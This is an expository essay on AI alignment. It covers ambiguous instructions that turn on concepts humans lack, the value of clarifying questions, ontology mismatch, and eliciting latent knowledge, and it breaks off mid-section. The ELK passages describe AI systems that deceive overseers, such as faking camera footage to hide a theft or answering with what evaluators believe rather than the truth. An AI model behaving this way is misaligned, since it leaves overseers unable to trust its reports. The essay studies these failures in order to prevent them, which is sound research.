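# Ambiguous Instructions an AI Cannot Ask About Because Humans Lack the Concepts

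## When an AI has no question to ask

Instructions in ordinary language usually leave something open. Someone who tells an assistant to book a table for Friday may mean this Friday or the next, and an AI system that notices the ambiguity can usually resolve it by asking. Asking fails when the possible meanings differ only in a way that the AI represents and the person has no concept of. The person can still reply, but the reply cannot depend on a distinction they do not make. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and it arises because such systems may come to describe the world using concepts that people lack.

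A world model is the internal representation that an agent, human or machine, uses to predict what will happen. An ontology is the set of concepts a world model uses to divide up the world. A walker's model of a wood contains trees, paths and birds, but a model that learned from satellite data might contain only patches that reflect infrared light differently. An ontology mismatch occurs when a concept in one ontology has no counterpart in the other. An inexpressible distinction is a difference that the AI represents but its user has no word or concept for. A reading is one possible interpretation of an instruction, and a clarifying question is one the AI asks to learn which reading the person intended.

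### What an answer is worth

Decision theory prices a question by how much better the asker can act on the answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best expected outcome once the answer is in, minus the best expected outcome without it:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

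Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the answer, $y$ whatever the AI then does, and $U$ the value of that to the user. In the left-hand term, the AI chooses $y$ after hearing the answer, and asking is valuable only because the AI can then choose differently for different answers. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that if the AI would do the same thing whatever the reply, the expected gain is exactly zero. Their assistant asks only when the value of asking, after subtracting for the user's effort in reading and replying, exceeds the value of acting at once.

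Suppose an AI manages a lake by controlling its sluices and pumps, and the owner tells it to "keep this lake as it is." In its world model, the AI distinguishes two microbial regimes, self-sustaining patterns that differ in which microbes dominate and how they pass nutrients around. No human has named or measured these regimes, and the water looks, smells and tests the same under both. The lake is now balanced between the two, but inflow is falling, and the lake will soon settle permanently into one or the other. Under reading 1 of the instruction, the lake stays "as it is" if it settles into the first regime, and under reading 2, if it settles into the second.

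Plan A moves the lake into the first regime and plan B into the second. Plan C maintains the balance by adding water from a nearby river, which does the lake some harm under either reading. The AI thinks the two readings are equally likely.

| Plan | Value under reading 1 | Value under reading 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| B | −30 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without an answer, the AI picks plan C and gets 4. With a perfectly reliable answer it picks plan A or plan B to match, and gets 10 either way. The answer is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the AI should ask if the question costs the owner less than 6 in time and bother. Suppose instead that the owner's reply has nothing to do with the reading. Having heard it, the AI still gives each reading a probability of one half, plans A and B still have an expected value of −10, and plan C is still the best. The question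 was worth 0, less whatever it cost to ask. (The table takes for granted that the owner intended one of the readings, at least in the sense that they would stand by it if they grasped the difference, which is open to doubt.)

A question can also be worthless even when its answer depends on the reading. If plan C were worth 12 under both readings, the AI would choose it whatever the owner said, so even a perfect answer would gain nothing. A common approach is to ask whatever will most reduce uncertainty about the person's intent. By that standard, a perfect answer in this example would get the highest possible score, even though it would change no decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two standards on a benchmark of ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model. The version that chose questions by their effect on the outcome reached its best correctness score, 0.55, after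 5.6 questions on average. The version that chose them to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and scored slightly lower, staying below 0.54.

Present-day language models often fail earlier, by not asking at all. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity when asked to judge a query, but rarely ask for clarification when simply given the query, and are even less likely to ask when they also have retrieved background text. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Better training can presumably fix this. The lake AI has a different problem, because it is ready to ask but has no question that would help.

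### Why rewording does not help

If the owner's concepts lump the two regimes together, the AI cannot solve the problem by phrasing its question better, and information theory gives a reason why.

Write $R$ for the intended reading, $M$ for everything in the owner's mind that could affect a reply, and $A$ for the reply. The reading can influence the reply only by way of the owner's mind, so the three form a chain, $R \to M \to A$. The mutual information $I(R;A)$ is the number of bits by which learning the reply reduces uncertainty about the reading. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about such chains,

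$$I(R;A) \le I(R;M).$$

An owner's answer cannot contain more information about the right reading than the owner's mind does. If the mind is in the same state whichever reading is right, $I(R;M)$ is zero, so $I(R;A)$ is zero too. The same inequality applies to follow-up questions, diagrams and a week of conversation, as long as they do not change the owner's concepts.

Bayes' rule gives the same result with numbers. Suppose that the owner, faced with "the first regime or the second?", says "the first" with probability 0.7, perhaps because it comes first in the sentence. They would do so with probability 0.7 under reading 1 and with probability 0.7 under reading 2. After hearing "the first", the AI's probability for reading 1 is

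$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.5,$$

which is where it started. The reply sounds like an answer all the same, and this makes asking risky as well as useless. An AI that took the words at face value would choose plan A in the belief that it was worth 10. Its true expected value is −10, so the AI would have done better by 14 had it never asked and gone with plan C.

Roboticists have encountered a milder version of this problem. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. Its prior is uniform from 0 to 10 metres per second, so asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve its uncertainty, but the user cannot tell those speeds apart. The paper measures the information in an answer by taking the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say and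 subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the user's preferences. If the user picks between the two speeds at random, both quantities are one bit and the difference is zero. The paper also proves that a popular way of choosing questions, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, gives its highest score to a question whose options are identical. A system that judges questions only by how useful the answer would be will keep asking questions that people cannot answer, such as those about microbial regimes.

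The robot's user has the concept of speed, so a wider gap between the options would restore the information, but the lake owner has no scale on which to widen the gap. Economists call this unawareness and distinguish it from ordinary ignorance. Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, describes it as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Schipper's model has richer and poorer vocabularies, each with its own set of possible situations, and moving from a richer vocabulary to a poorer one erases whatever the poorer one cannot express. Several situations in the AI's terms thus become a single situation in the owner's. Someone who is unaware of an event is therefore also unaware of its negation. An owner who cannot think "the first regime survives" cannot think "the first regime dies out" either, so asking the opposite question does not help.

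An AI could in theory detect unawareness from people's choices. Schipper imagines the buyer of a firm who has never thought of a particular lawsuit and who compares three contracts. In the first, the buyer bears the cost of the suit. In the second, the seller bears it. In the third, the seller bears it but collects a payment from the buyer if no suit occurs. A buyer who was certain that the suit would not happen would be indifferent between the first two but would object to the third. A buyer who had thought of the suit could be indifferent between all three only by treating both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" as impossible. That cannot be the case, so the remaining explanation for such indifference is that the buyer has no conception of the suit. The AI could learn from a similar test that the lake owner lacks the concept of the regimes, but not which regime to keep.

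### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Ratings and comparisons are also answers, and AI developers train systems on large numbers of them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out how much such feedback can reveal. They define a person's ontology as a function that assigns to each possible course of events a list of feature strengths, one number for each concept that the person's values depend on. The value of a course of events is the sum of those strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes the feature. The person may be unable to work out the true strengths. They form beliefs about the strengths from what they observe and base their ratings on those beliefs.

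Suppose that the AI knows every rating the person would ever give and also knows exactly how the person forms beliefs. What remains uncertain about the person's values is then the set

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V}).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ maps feature weights to ratings, and its kernel, $\ker \mathcal{E}$, contains the changes to the weights that alter no rating. $\mathcal{V}$ is the space of weights that the AI considers possible, and $\Lambda$ maps weights to the values of actual events. The set contains every change in what the person cares about that leaves all their ratings the same. When such a change also alters the value of actual events, the person's feedback does not determine how they value those events.

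The lake fits this formula. Let the two features be the survival of the first regime and the survival of the second. Under reading 1 the owner's weights on them are 10 and −30, and under reading 2 they are −30 and 10. Nothing the owner observes favours either regime, so they credit each feature at one half. Their rating is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−30) = −10 under reading 1 and also −10 under reading 2, although the real value of plan A differs by 40 between the readings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), whose model Lang and Forré generalise, shows similarly that even with infinite comparison data and a correct model of the human, no learning algorithm can remove the ambiguity without further assumptions.

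This result is fragile. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity vanishes once the person's beliefs about their observations vary enough to span the features, and the lake requires very little variation. If one observation led the owner to assign probabilities of 0.6 to the first regime and 0.4 to the second, their rating would be −6 under reading 1 and −14 under reading 2, and the AI could tell the readings apart. An actual lake manager would learn less from such a faint cue, because real ratings are noisy and Lang and Forré consider an exact model of anyone's beliefs unrealistic. Still, the owner's feedback is wholly uninformative only if no cue exists at all, which is a much stronger condition than the owner having no word for the regimes.

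In the model, the lake example also assumes that the owner's values respond to some feature that separates the regimes but is missing from the owner's beliefs. Otherwise both outcomes would have the same value, and the table could not assign them 10 and −30. Lang and Forré allow for such values. Their example is a person who cares whether a mathematical proof is correct but lacks the competence to check it. That person at least has the concept of correctness, which makes the case easier to accept than the lake example.

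### Four obstacles that look alike

"Humans lack the concept" can describe several problems, which differ in whether anyone could overcome them. A limit is practical if more time, better tools or better teaching could remove it, and in-principle if no amount of these could remove it for human minds.

The mildest problem is a concept without a word. Suppose, changing the example slightly, that the owner swims in the lake every morning and has noticed that the water feels softer in some weeks, and that the softness goes with the first regime. The owner has no name for it but could easily say which kind of morning they prefer. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions a similar case, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which English speakers can grasp but must describe at length. In such cases the person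 can already tell the readings apart and lacks only a short way to express the difference in a reply. A long description or a pair of samples is enough to overcome this small practical limit.

A person may instead lack the concept but be able to learn it. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish this from lacking only the word, since a new word lets people refer to something briefly but does not by itself make them understand it. They cite a project in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Teaching changes $M$, the middle of the chain. Once the owner's mind can vary with the reading, the inequality no longer forces the information to zero, and the lake question can again be worth up to 6, minus what the owner gives up to take the lessons. That may well justify an afternoon with a good explanation, but probably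 not a doctorate in microbial ecology. The owner may even learn a little from being asked the question. Schipper discusses a variant in which a decision maker who reads the fine print of an option becomes aware of things they had not considered.

A concept that no human could hold would be an in-principle limit. Hewitt and colleagues come near this idea with a condition they call proximity, which they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Under this condition, a new word succeeds only if it names something the learner does not yet understand but could understand with help. Some machine concepts might be beyond everyone's reach, even with help. Hewitt and colleagues predict, without offering proof, that humans will remain unable to reason over adversarial examples, such as prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically alters a model's response. A failed lesson is weak evidence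 for an in-principle limit, because a concept that nobody can learn looks the same as one that nobody has learned yet.

Even if every distinction is easy to express, there may be too many to ask about. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating, what wood the table is made of, or any of countless other things, and the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. They trained an assistant to choose questions by their likely effect on the result and tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people, who matched a set of reference images better while answering fewer questions and spending less time. Choosing questions well saves a good deal of time and effort, but it cannot make the number of distinctions small. If the AI's model of the lake had 10,000 independent variables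 that mattered, and the owner could settle one every ten seconds, the interview would take about 28 hours.

The number of variables and the time needed to teach each one can also combine. If each of those 10,000 variables took a month to learn, the owner could learn any one of them, but learning them all would take more than 800 years. Each barrier alone is practical, but together they come close to an in-principle limit for one person. A large team could divide the work.

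Experiments with clarifying assistants address the problem of number but barely address the missing concept. Pranav M R and colleagues train their assistant with a simulated user that answers from a complete description in natural language, so every missing detail can be put into words. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that also writes its hypotheses about the user's intent in natural language, five at a time in the question-answering task. Neither design can represent an interpretation that no sentence expresses. If such an assistant managed the lake, it would list "keep the lake as it is" as a single hypothesis, calculate that asking about it had no value, and settle the lake into one of the regimes without recording that there had been a choice.

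People disagree about how much of this problem will last. One hope is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, so that inexpressible distinctions become rare. Hewitt and colleagues consider this view and reject it because superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap. Another hope is that existing words are enough, since a long enough description can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues hold that people need new words and must learn the machine concepts those words stand for. Pessimists reply that some concepts may be beyond human minds, in which case teaching will not help. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge try to get the AI to report what it knows, whatever a human would have believed. A more deflationary position is that the instruction never covered the difference between the two regimes, so there is no intended reading for the AI to miss.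 In practice, the AI can ask about consequences that the owner does understand, or take something like plan C.

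## Eliciting latent knowledge and the failure to translate

The AI could try to translate its uncertainty into concepts the lake owner has before asking a question. Researchers have studied translation between world models for other reasons, mainly to find out whether an AI can keep its goal when its concepts change and whether people can get it to report what it knows. Their work provides the strongest argument that a translation can lose what the AI needs to ask about, without anyone noticing.

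### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that an agent can become unable to apply its own goal by learning more about the world. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the agent can no longer work out how good a given state is.

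De Blanc's remedy is to map the new ontology onto the old one. Let $U$ give the value of each state in the old ontology, $O_0$, and let $\phi$ take each state of the new ontology, $O_1$, to a state of the old one. The agent can then value a new state $s$ at

$$U(\phi(s)).$$

The map may also spread a new state over several old ones with different probabilities, in which case the value is an average.

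To choose $\phi$, de Blanc treats each ontology as a model with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A second map goes from the old ontology back to the new one. If the maps are good, the agent can translate a state, predict the effect of an action in the other model, translate the result back and get nearly what the first model would have predicted. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data when one probability distribution is used in place of another, and searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

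In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched each old end with the corresponding new end and split the new middle position between the two old middle ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal therefore carried over unchanged. Had the goal been to stand in the second of the four positions, the agent would have valued the new middle position about half as much as its target, although the programmers had never expressed a view on it.

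In the lake example, $\phi$ must map both regimes to the owner's single state, "the lake as it is", so $U(\phi(s))$ must be the same for both. No utility function written in the owner's terms could assign 10 to one and −30 to the other.

De Blanc's score would still show a loss. Suppose that the lake has settled and that each regime persists whatever the AI does. Translating the first regime into the owner's model and back gives each regime a probability of one half, whereas the AI's own model gives the first a probability of one. The loss is one bit. The second regime adds another, and no choice of maps brings the total below two bits for each available action. The AI could therefore tell that the owner's model leaves something out, but not which regime to keep, because the score is two bits whichever one the owner would have preferred.

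The method has limited practical use. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It also requires both models to be written out in full, and nobody can do that for a person's model.

### Answering from the world or from the video

An AI that answers people's questions needs a similar map from its own model to replies in their language. Some notation helps distinguish the right map from a tempting wrong one.

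The human's world model has four parts. $S$ is the set of courses of events the human can conceive of, such as a cat walking into a room and staying there. $P$ is a probability distribution over $S$, and covers both what the human expects to find at the start and how they expect things to move and change. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos. $O$ is a function that gives the observation each course of events would produce. There is also an answer rule, which takes a question and a probability distribution over $S$ and returns a reply. A person who sees the observation $\omega$ and hears the question $q$ updates by Bayes' rule and then applies the answer rule:

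$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

(This is an idealised person, who makes no slips in reasoning.)

The AI has its own courses of events $S'$, its own probabilities $P'$ and its own function $O'$, but shares the observations $\Omega$. Nothing in $S'$ need correspond neatly to a cat or a room. To answer as intended, the AI needs a correspondence $c$ that takes each element of $S'$ to an element of $S$. It does its inference in its own model, translates the result and only then applies the answer rule:

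$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\ c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

Suppose a video shows a diamond on a pedestal, and the question is whether the diamond is there. A person who thinks that one such video in a hundred is a fake hiding a theft, and who sees nothing odd about this one, is 99% confident that the diamond is there, so HumanAnswer is "yes". The AI's model includes the camera's electronics, and from the same footage the AI concludes with 97% confidence that someone has taken the diamond and faked the picture. The correspondence $c$ maps this to a 97% chance that the diamond is gone, so IntendedAnswer is "no".

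An AI can also produce HumanAnswer through a kind of translation. It uses its own model to predict the video, then fills in the human's model from the video, as a viewer would. This method doesn't use $c$, which may be a very complicated function, so a learning algorithm that favours simple solutions could wrongly settle on HumanAnswer.

Even the right correspondence usually discards information. If the AI models bacteria and the human has no concept of them, $c$ drops every fact about which bacteria live where. In the human's model, people fall ill from time to time, and the effects of the bacteria look random.

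### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might put a convincing picture in front of the camera while a thief steals the diamond. The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not predict the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows in such cases rather than what a human would believe.

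An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on cases so simple that people are sure what happened, and hope its answers stay truthful in harder ones. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the human use Bayes nets, networks of variables whose arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

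Training could produce a direct translator (IntendedAnswer), which works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables, here by checking every point in space for the diamond. It could also produce a human simulator (HumanAnswer), which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. People could tell what had happened in every training case, so both reporters give the same correct answers. If the people labeling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces them. The training answers therefore do not favor a direct translator, though this does not show that training will produce a human simulator.

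Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would distinguish a reporter that translates what the AI knows from one that simulates a human onlooker. Someone who secretly designs a trick knows how it works, so they can correctly label cases that would fool an onlooker. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software flaws, for example, an onlooker might never think to check that one. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a more thorough onlooker who checks all hundred. AI assistants could also teach people new science so that they understand subtler tricks, but a reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that such teaching can produce.

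The tie would break if people learned everything relevant that the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues object that the teaching might take much more computation than training the predictor did. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training, so the approach fails by their standard, though the obstacle is a practical one. Their last attempt skips the teaching and searches directly for the change to the human's model that gives the best predictions. In the worst case, an ontology mismatch, the best model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and a person who adopted it could no longer label anything but the footage itself. Even then, they think people who studied the new model might find a connection with familiar objects that seems obvious in hindsight, perhaps after a few years' work, but they have no procedure for finding it.

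Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain the human's entire model, whereas a direct translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, so a preference for simplicity might favour the translator. But those definitions can grow more complicated as the predictor grows, while the human's model stays the same size. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is there or convincingly faked, but a reporter can earn that reward by randomising its behaviour.

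ELK may still be possible. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and he and his two coauthors did not know whether matching the AI's model to the human's accounted for 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe ontology mismatch among the features that make the problem particularly hard. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the mismatch will look like a clean change of physics, with atoms in place of solid objects, and worry more about models that do part of their work in ways that have no short explanation.

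### When the AI has to write the question

A perfect direct translator would solve the problem of the vault and leave the lake as it was.

| What happens | Question | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Is the diamond still there? | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Is the diamond still there? | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | Is the diamond still there? | Yes | No |
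| The lake settles into the first regime | Is the lake still as it was? | Yes | Yes |
| The lake settles into the second regime | Is the lake still as it was? | Yes | Yes |

In the third row the human can ask a good question, and the danger is a false answer. Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to such cases. They count an answer as a clear failure when the question is unambiguously about something in the world, the person roughly understands the effects of that thing, and the AI knows that another answer is better. The diamond meets these conditions, but the regimes do not, because the owner cannot ask about them. In ELK the human asks the question and the AI answers it, but a clarifying question has to come from the AI, which has no way to phrase it in the owner's language.

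What an AI does instead depends on when it translates. Suppose it translates the readings first and then checks whether they differ. Since $c$ takes both regimes to "the lake as it is", the two readings, each with probability one half, become a single reading with probability 1. The AI had one bit of uncertainty in its own terms about what the owner wanted, and after translation it has none. If the owner asks whether anything about the instruction is unclear, the AI will say no. That reply is correct given the translated beliefs, so a test that compared the AI's statements with those beliefs would find no dishonesty.

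Suppose instead that the AI notices the difference in its own terms and asks the closest question it can put into words, such as "Would you rather I put clear water or plenty of fish first?" The owner has a firm view and says clear water. Unlike a guess between "the first regime" and "the second", this answer is sincere and reliable, but the water is equally clear in both regimes, so the answer gives the AI no information about the readings. An AI that took it as settling the matter could go as badly wrong as one that trusted a guess. The owner might have admitted to being unsure about a confusing question, but has no reason to suspect that this easy one was the wrong question to ask.

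Training could make this worse in the same way as in the vault. Suppose developers train an AI to ask clarifying questions and have people rate how well each question brings out what was unclear. The AI could earn high ratings by asking about the differences that matter most in its own model, or by asking whatever a person would expect a careful assistant to ask. The two policies produce the same questions in training cases where people can see all the ambiguity. Where people cannot see some of it, the questions differ, and raters would favour the familiar question over one about microbial regimes. No one has observed this in a trained system. It is an extension of the argument about reporters and relies on the same feature of training.

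The vault's owner could also discover the deception later by opening the vault, whereas the lake's owner could inspect the water for years and see nothing wrong unless the regime eventually affected something they had a concept for. Christiano and colleagues hope to build safe systems using only questions about mundane outcomes that people understand. This would avoid the need for the missing sentence without supplying it.

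### What the proofs cover

Later work has tried to turn the informal argument into theorems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and the score it receives. The arrows into a decision show what the AI can observe when deciding. A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable in the AI's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally be honest without being truthful.

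Their theorems concern robustly capable agents, which choose the best available policy no matter how the probabilities in their environment shift. If the people or mechanisms that evaluate the answers make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, giving the answers that the evaluator believes. The other result covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels every training program correctly but would miss a subtle bug planted by an adversary. If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of an honest one.

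This supports the argument about the vault, though the paper's title is stronger than the result. The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely honesty is. It also applies only to methods that don't favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. It might not apply to a method that examined the network's internals, or to a learning algorithm that happened to favour honest agents.

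Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers agree on what the variables are, and that every question picks out one of them by a unique name. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. The lake example violates the assumption because the variable "which regime" has no name in the owner's language, so their theorems don't settle whether the AI could ask about it. The theorems do show that a failure like the one in the vault can occur without any mismatch. Giving the owner and the AI the same concepts would let the owner ask about the regimes, but it would not guarantee an honest reply.

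### Would automatic translation prove too much?

One argument against translation is meant to show that no algorithm could translate safely from human answers alone. Such an algorithm would take people's answers to easy cases and return a reporter for harder ones. The reporter would never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it would settle at least one case that people could not. People could then add that case to the data and run the algorithm again. Each round would extend the human concept further, and after enough rounds a finite set of answers about simple situations would seem to settle every situation, including those no person has understood. Settling them correctly would require knowing what people care about, and that information appears to have no source, so on this argument no such algorithm exists.

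For example, a surgical robot might have a plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. All the organs would work, but life on Earth is built from molecules with a particular handedness, so the dog would seem healthy and then starve because it could not live on any available food. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness could have labelled thousands of dogs as healthy or ill without giving any hint about this one. Carrying the dog across the room is also a simple geometrical change, but it does no harm, and nobody would mind a mirror-image diamond. To sort these cases correctly, the algorithm would need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, which the labels alone may not reveal.

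The argument has several gaps as a proof, and its proponents concede that they do not have a formal impossibility result. An algorithm could keep settling new cases forever without ever reaching all of them. For example, it could spend each round learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text, and learn nothing else. Repetition also adds no evidence, so the rounds may only be a slow way of calculating what the original answers already implied. Those answers could imply a great deal, since people often pick up one another's concepts from a few examples. Nor does anyone expect perfect reliability. If each round independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that a hundred rounds were all right would be about 37%, so there is no paradox in an algorithm whose confidence falls in this way as it moves away from the labelled cases.

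For the lake, the most important gap in the argument is its assumption that every case has a true answer. A reporter could return "ambiguous" where the human concept doesn't determine an answer, and a planner could avoid such cases without resolving them. An AI that did this reliably would at least not silently choose an interpretation for the lake. But it would have to know which cases the concept leaves undetermined. The owner's "as it is" might cover both regimes equally, as "healthy" covers a dog on either side of the room, or it might not settle the matter, and the owner's answers so far fit both possibilities. The argument therefore doesn't establish an in-principle limit on translation, but it does show that labelled examples can leave open even whether there is an ambiguity to report.

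### Cheap truth

Even a reporter that translates can go wrong if what the words refer to is left open. In logic, an interpretation assigns each term in a language to something in a domain, and a sentence is true or false only relative to an interpretation. A reporter's training can be seen as a search for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes the human's answers true. A great many interpretations may do this, and most of them are not what the human meant.

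Suppose ten yes-or-no features inside the predictor are relevant to whether the diamond is there. They have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and an interpretation of "the diamond is there" marks each combination as true or false. If people correctly label 1,000 different combinations, 24 remain unlabeled, so $2^{24}$ interpretations, nearly 17 million, agree with every label. If none of the labeled cases involves a faked picture, one of these interpretations takes "the diamond is there" to mean that the camera shows a diamond. A reporter that used this interpretation would say the diamond is there even when the picture is faked, and it would never contradict the predictor, which correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

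More labels and a preference for simple interpretations would remove most of the 17 million. A stronger version of the argument does not depend on a shortage of labels. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could learn such a procedure. It would work out what the person was going to say and then, given enough states, construct an interpretation of the predictor's states that made it true. Its answers would be as misleading as a human simulator's, even though each one passed as a translation.

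This second reporter probably shouldn't be called a translator, since it reinterprets the predictor's states to suit each set of answers. Requiring one fixed interpretation that matches the role each state plays in the predictor's calculations would exclude it. That requirement is hard to enforce when people's answers are the only feedback. Someone learning a foreign language is corrected by its speakers, but the reporter gets no such corrections from the predictor when it misinterprets a state. The proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the network's internals, so the remedy depends on how well they can interpret those internals.

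In the vault case, such researchers would at least know what they were looking for. People use "diamond" to mean the stone, not a picture of it, and would say so if someone showed them the trick. In the lake case, the AI could take "as it is" to allow either regime, only the first, or only the second. All three interpretations fit everything the owner has said about the lake, and if the AI showed the owner the result of each, the water would look the same to them.

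## Whether humans and AIs will share concepts

In the lake example, an AI has a concept its owner lacks. One reply is that this will seldom happen, because minds that have to predict the same world will form much the same concepts. If so, an AI unsure about an instruction could nearly always express its uncertainty in terms people already use.

Ordinary life offers some support for this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, which is too few to single out one meaning from all the logically possible ones. Babies must therefore rule out most meanings before they hear the word, and must arrive at much the same candidates as the adults around them. Researchers have also found features inside neural networks that seem to match human concepts, and have had some success in merging separate networks into one. This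 would be surprising if each network represented the world in its own way.

### The pointers problem and natural abstraction

The alignment researcher John Wentworth came to this idea through a puzzle about human values, which he sets out in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about latent variables, which they can only infer. Someone may want a stranger to be happy, not just to smile. They may also value the happiness of people they will never hear of, or even of ghosts. An AI that serves this person faces the pointers problem of working out what in its own world model, if anything, corresponds to "happiness" or "ghost". The AI may predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but the things the person cares about may not exist in its own.

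Humans and AIs are more likely to share the concept "tree" than the concept "ghost", since nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals a lot about the others. Wentworth suggests that even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern, because noticing it improves predictions.

He generalised this in 2021 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* breaks it into three claims:

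- Most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary that is much smaller than the system itself.
- The concepts people use every day are these summaries.
- A wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, if balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are unpredictable. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction, because they stay the same. A human and a machine would therefore both settle on these quantities.

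Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical and the third partly mathematical, and he wrote in 2021 that researchers lacked the tools to test them. If all three are true, they would solve much of the pointers problem, which is to find what in the AI's model matches a given human concept. To ask a clarifying question, however, the AI needs a human concept that matches one of its own. The difference would not matter if humans and the AI had exactly the same concepts. But an AI that had every human concept and many more would understand what the lake owner cared about and could still be unable to ask about the regimes.

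### When one concept determines another

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes the direction of the match explicit. Suppose an AI and a person both predict some data, which they divide into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements from two places or at two times. The AI and the person give the same probability to every possible outcome of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, but may explain the data with entirely different latent variables.

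A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent given its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

For someone who knows a mediating latent, looking at one part gives no further help in predicting the other. A latent $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if either part is enough to work it out, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

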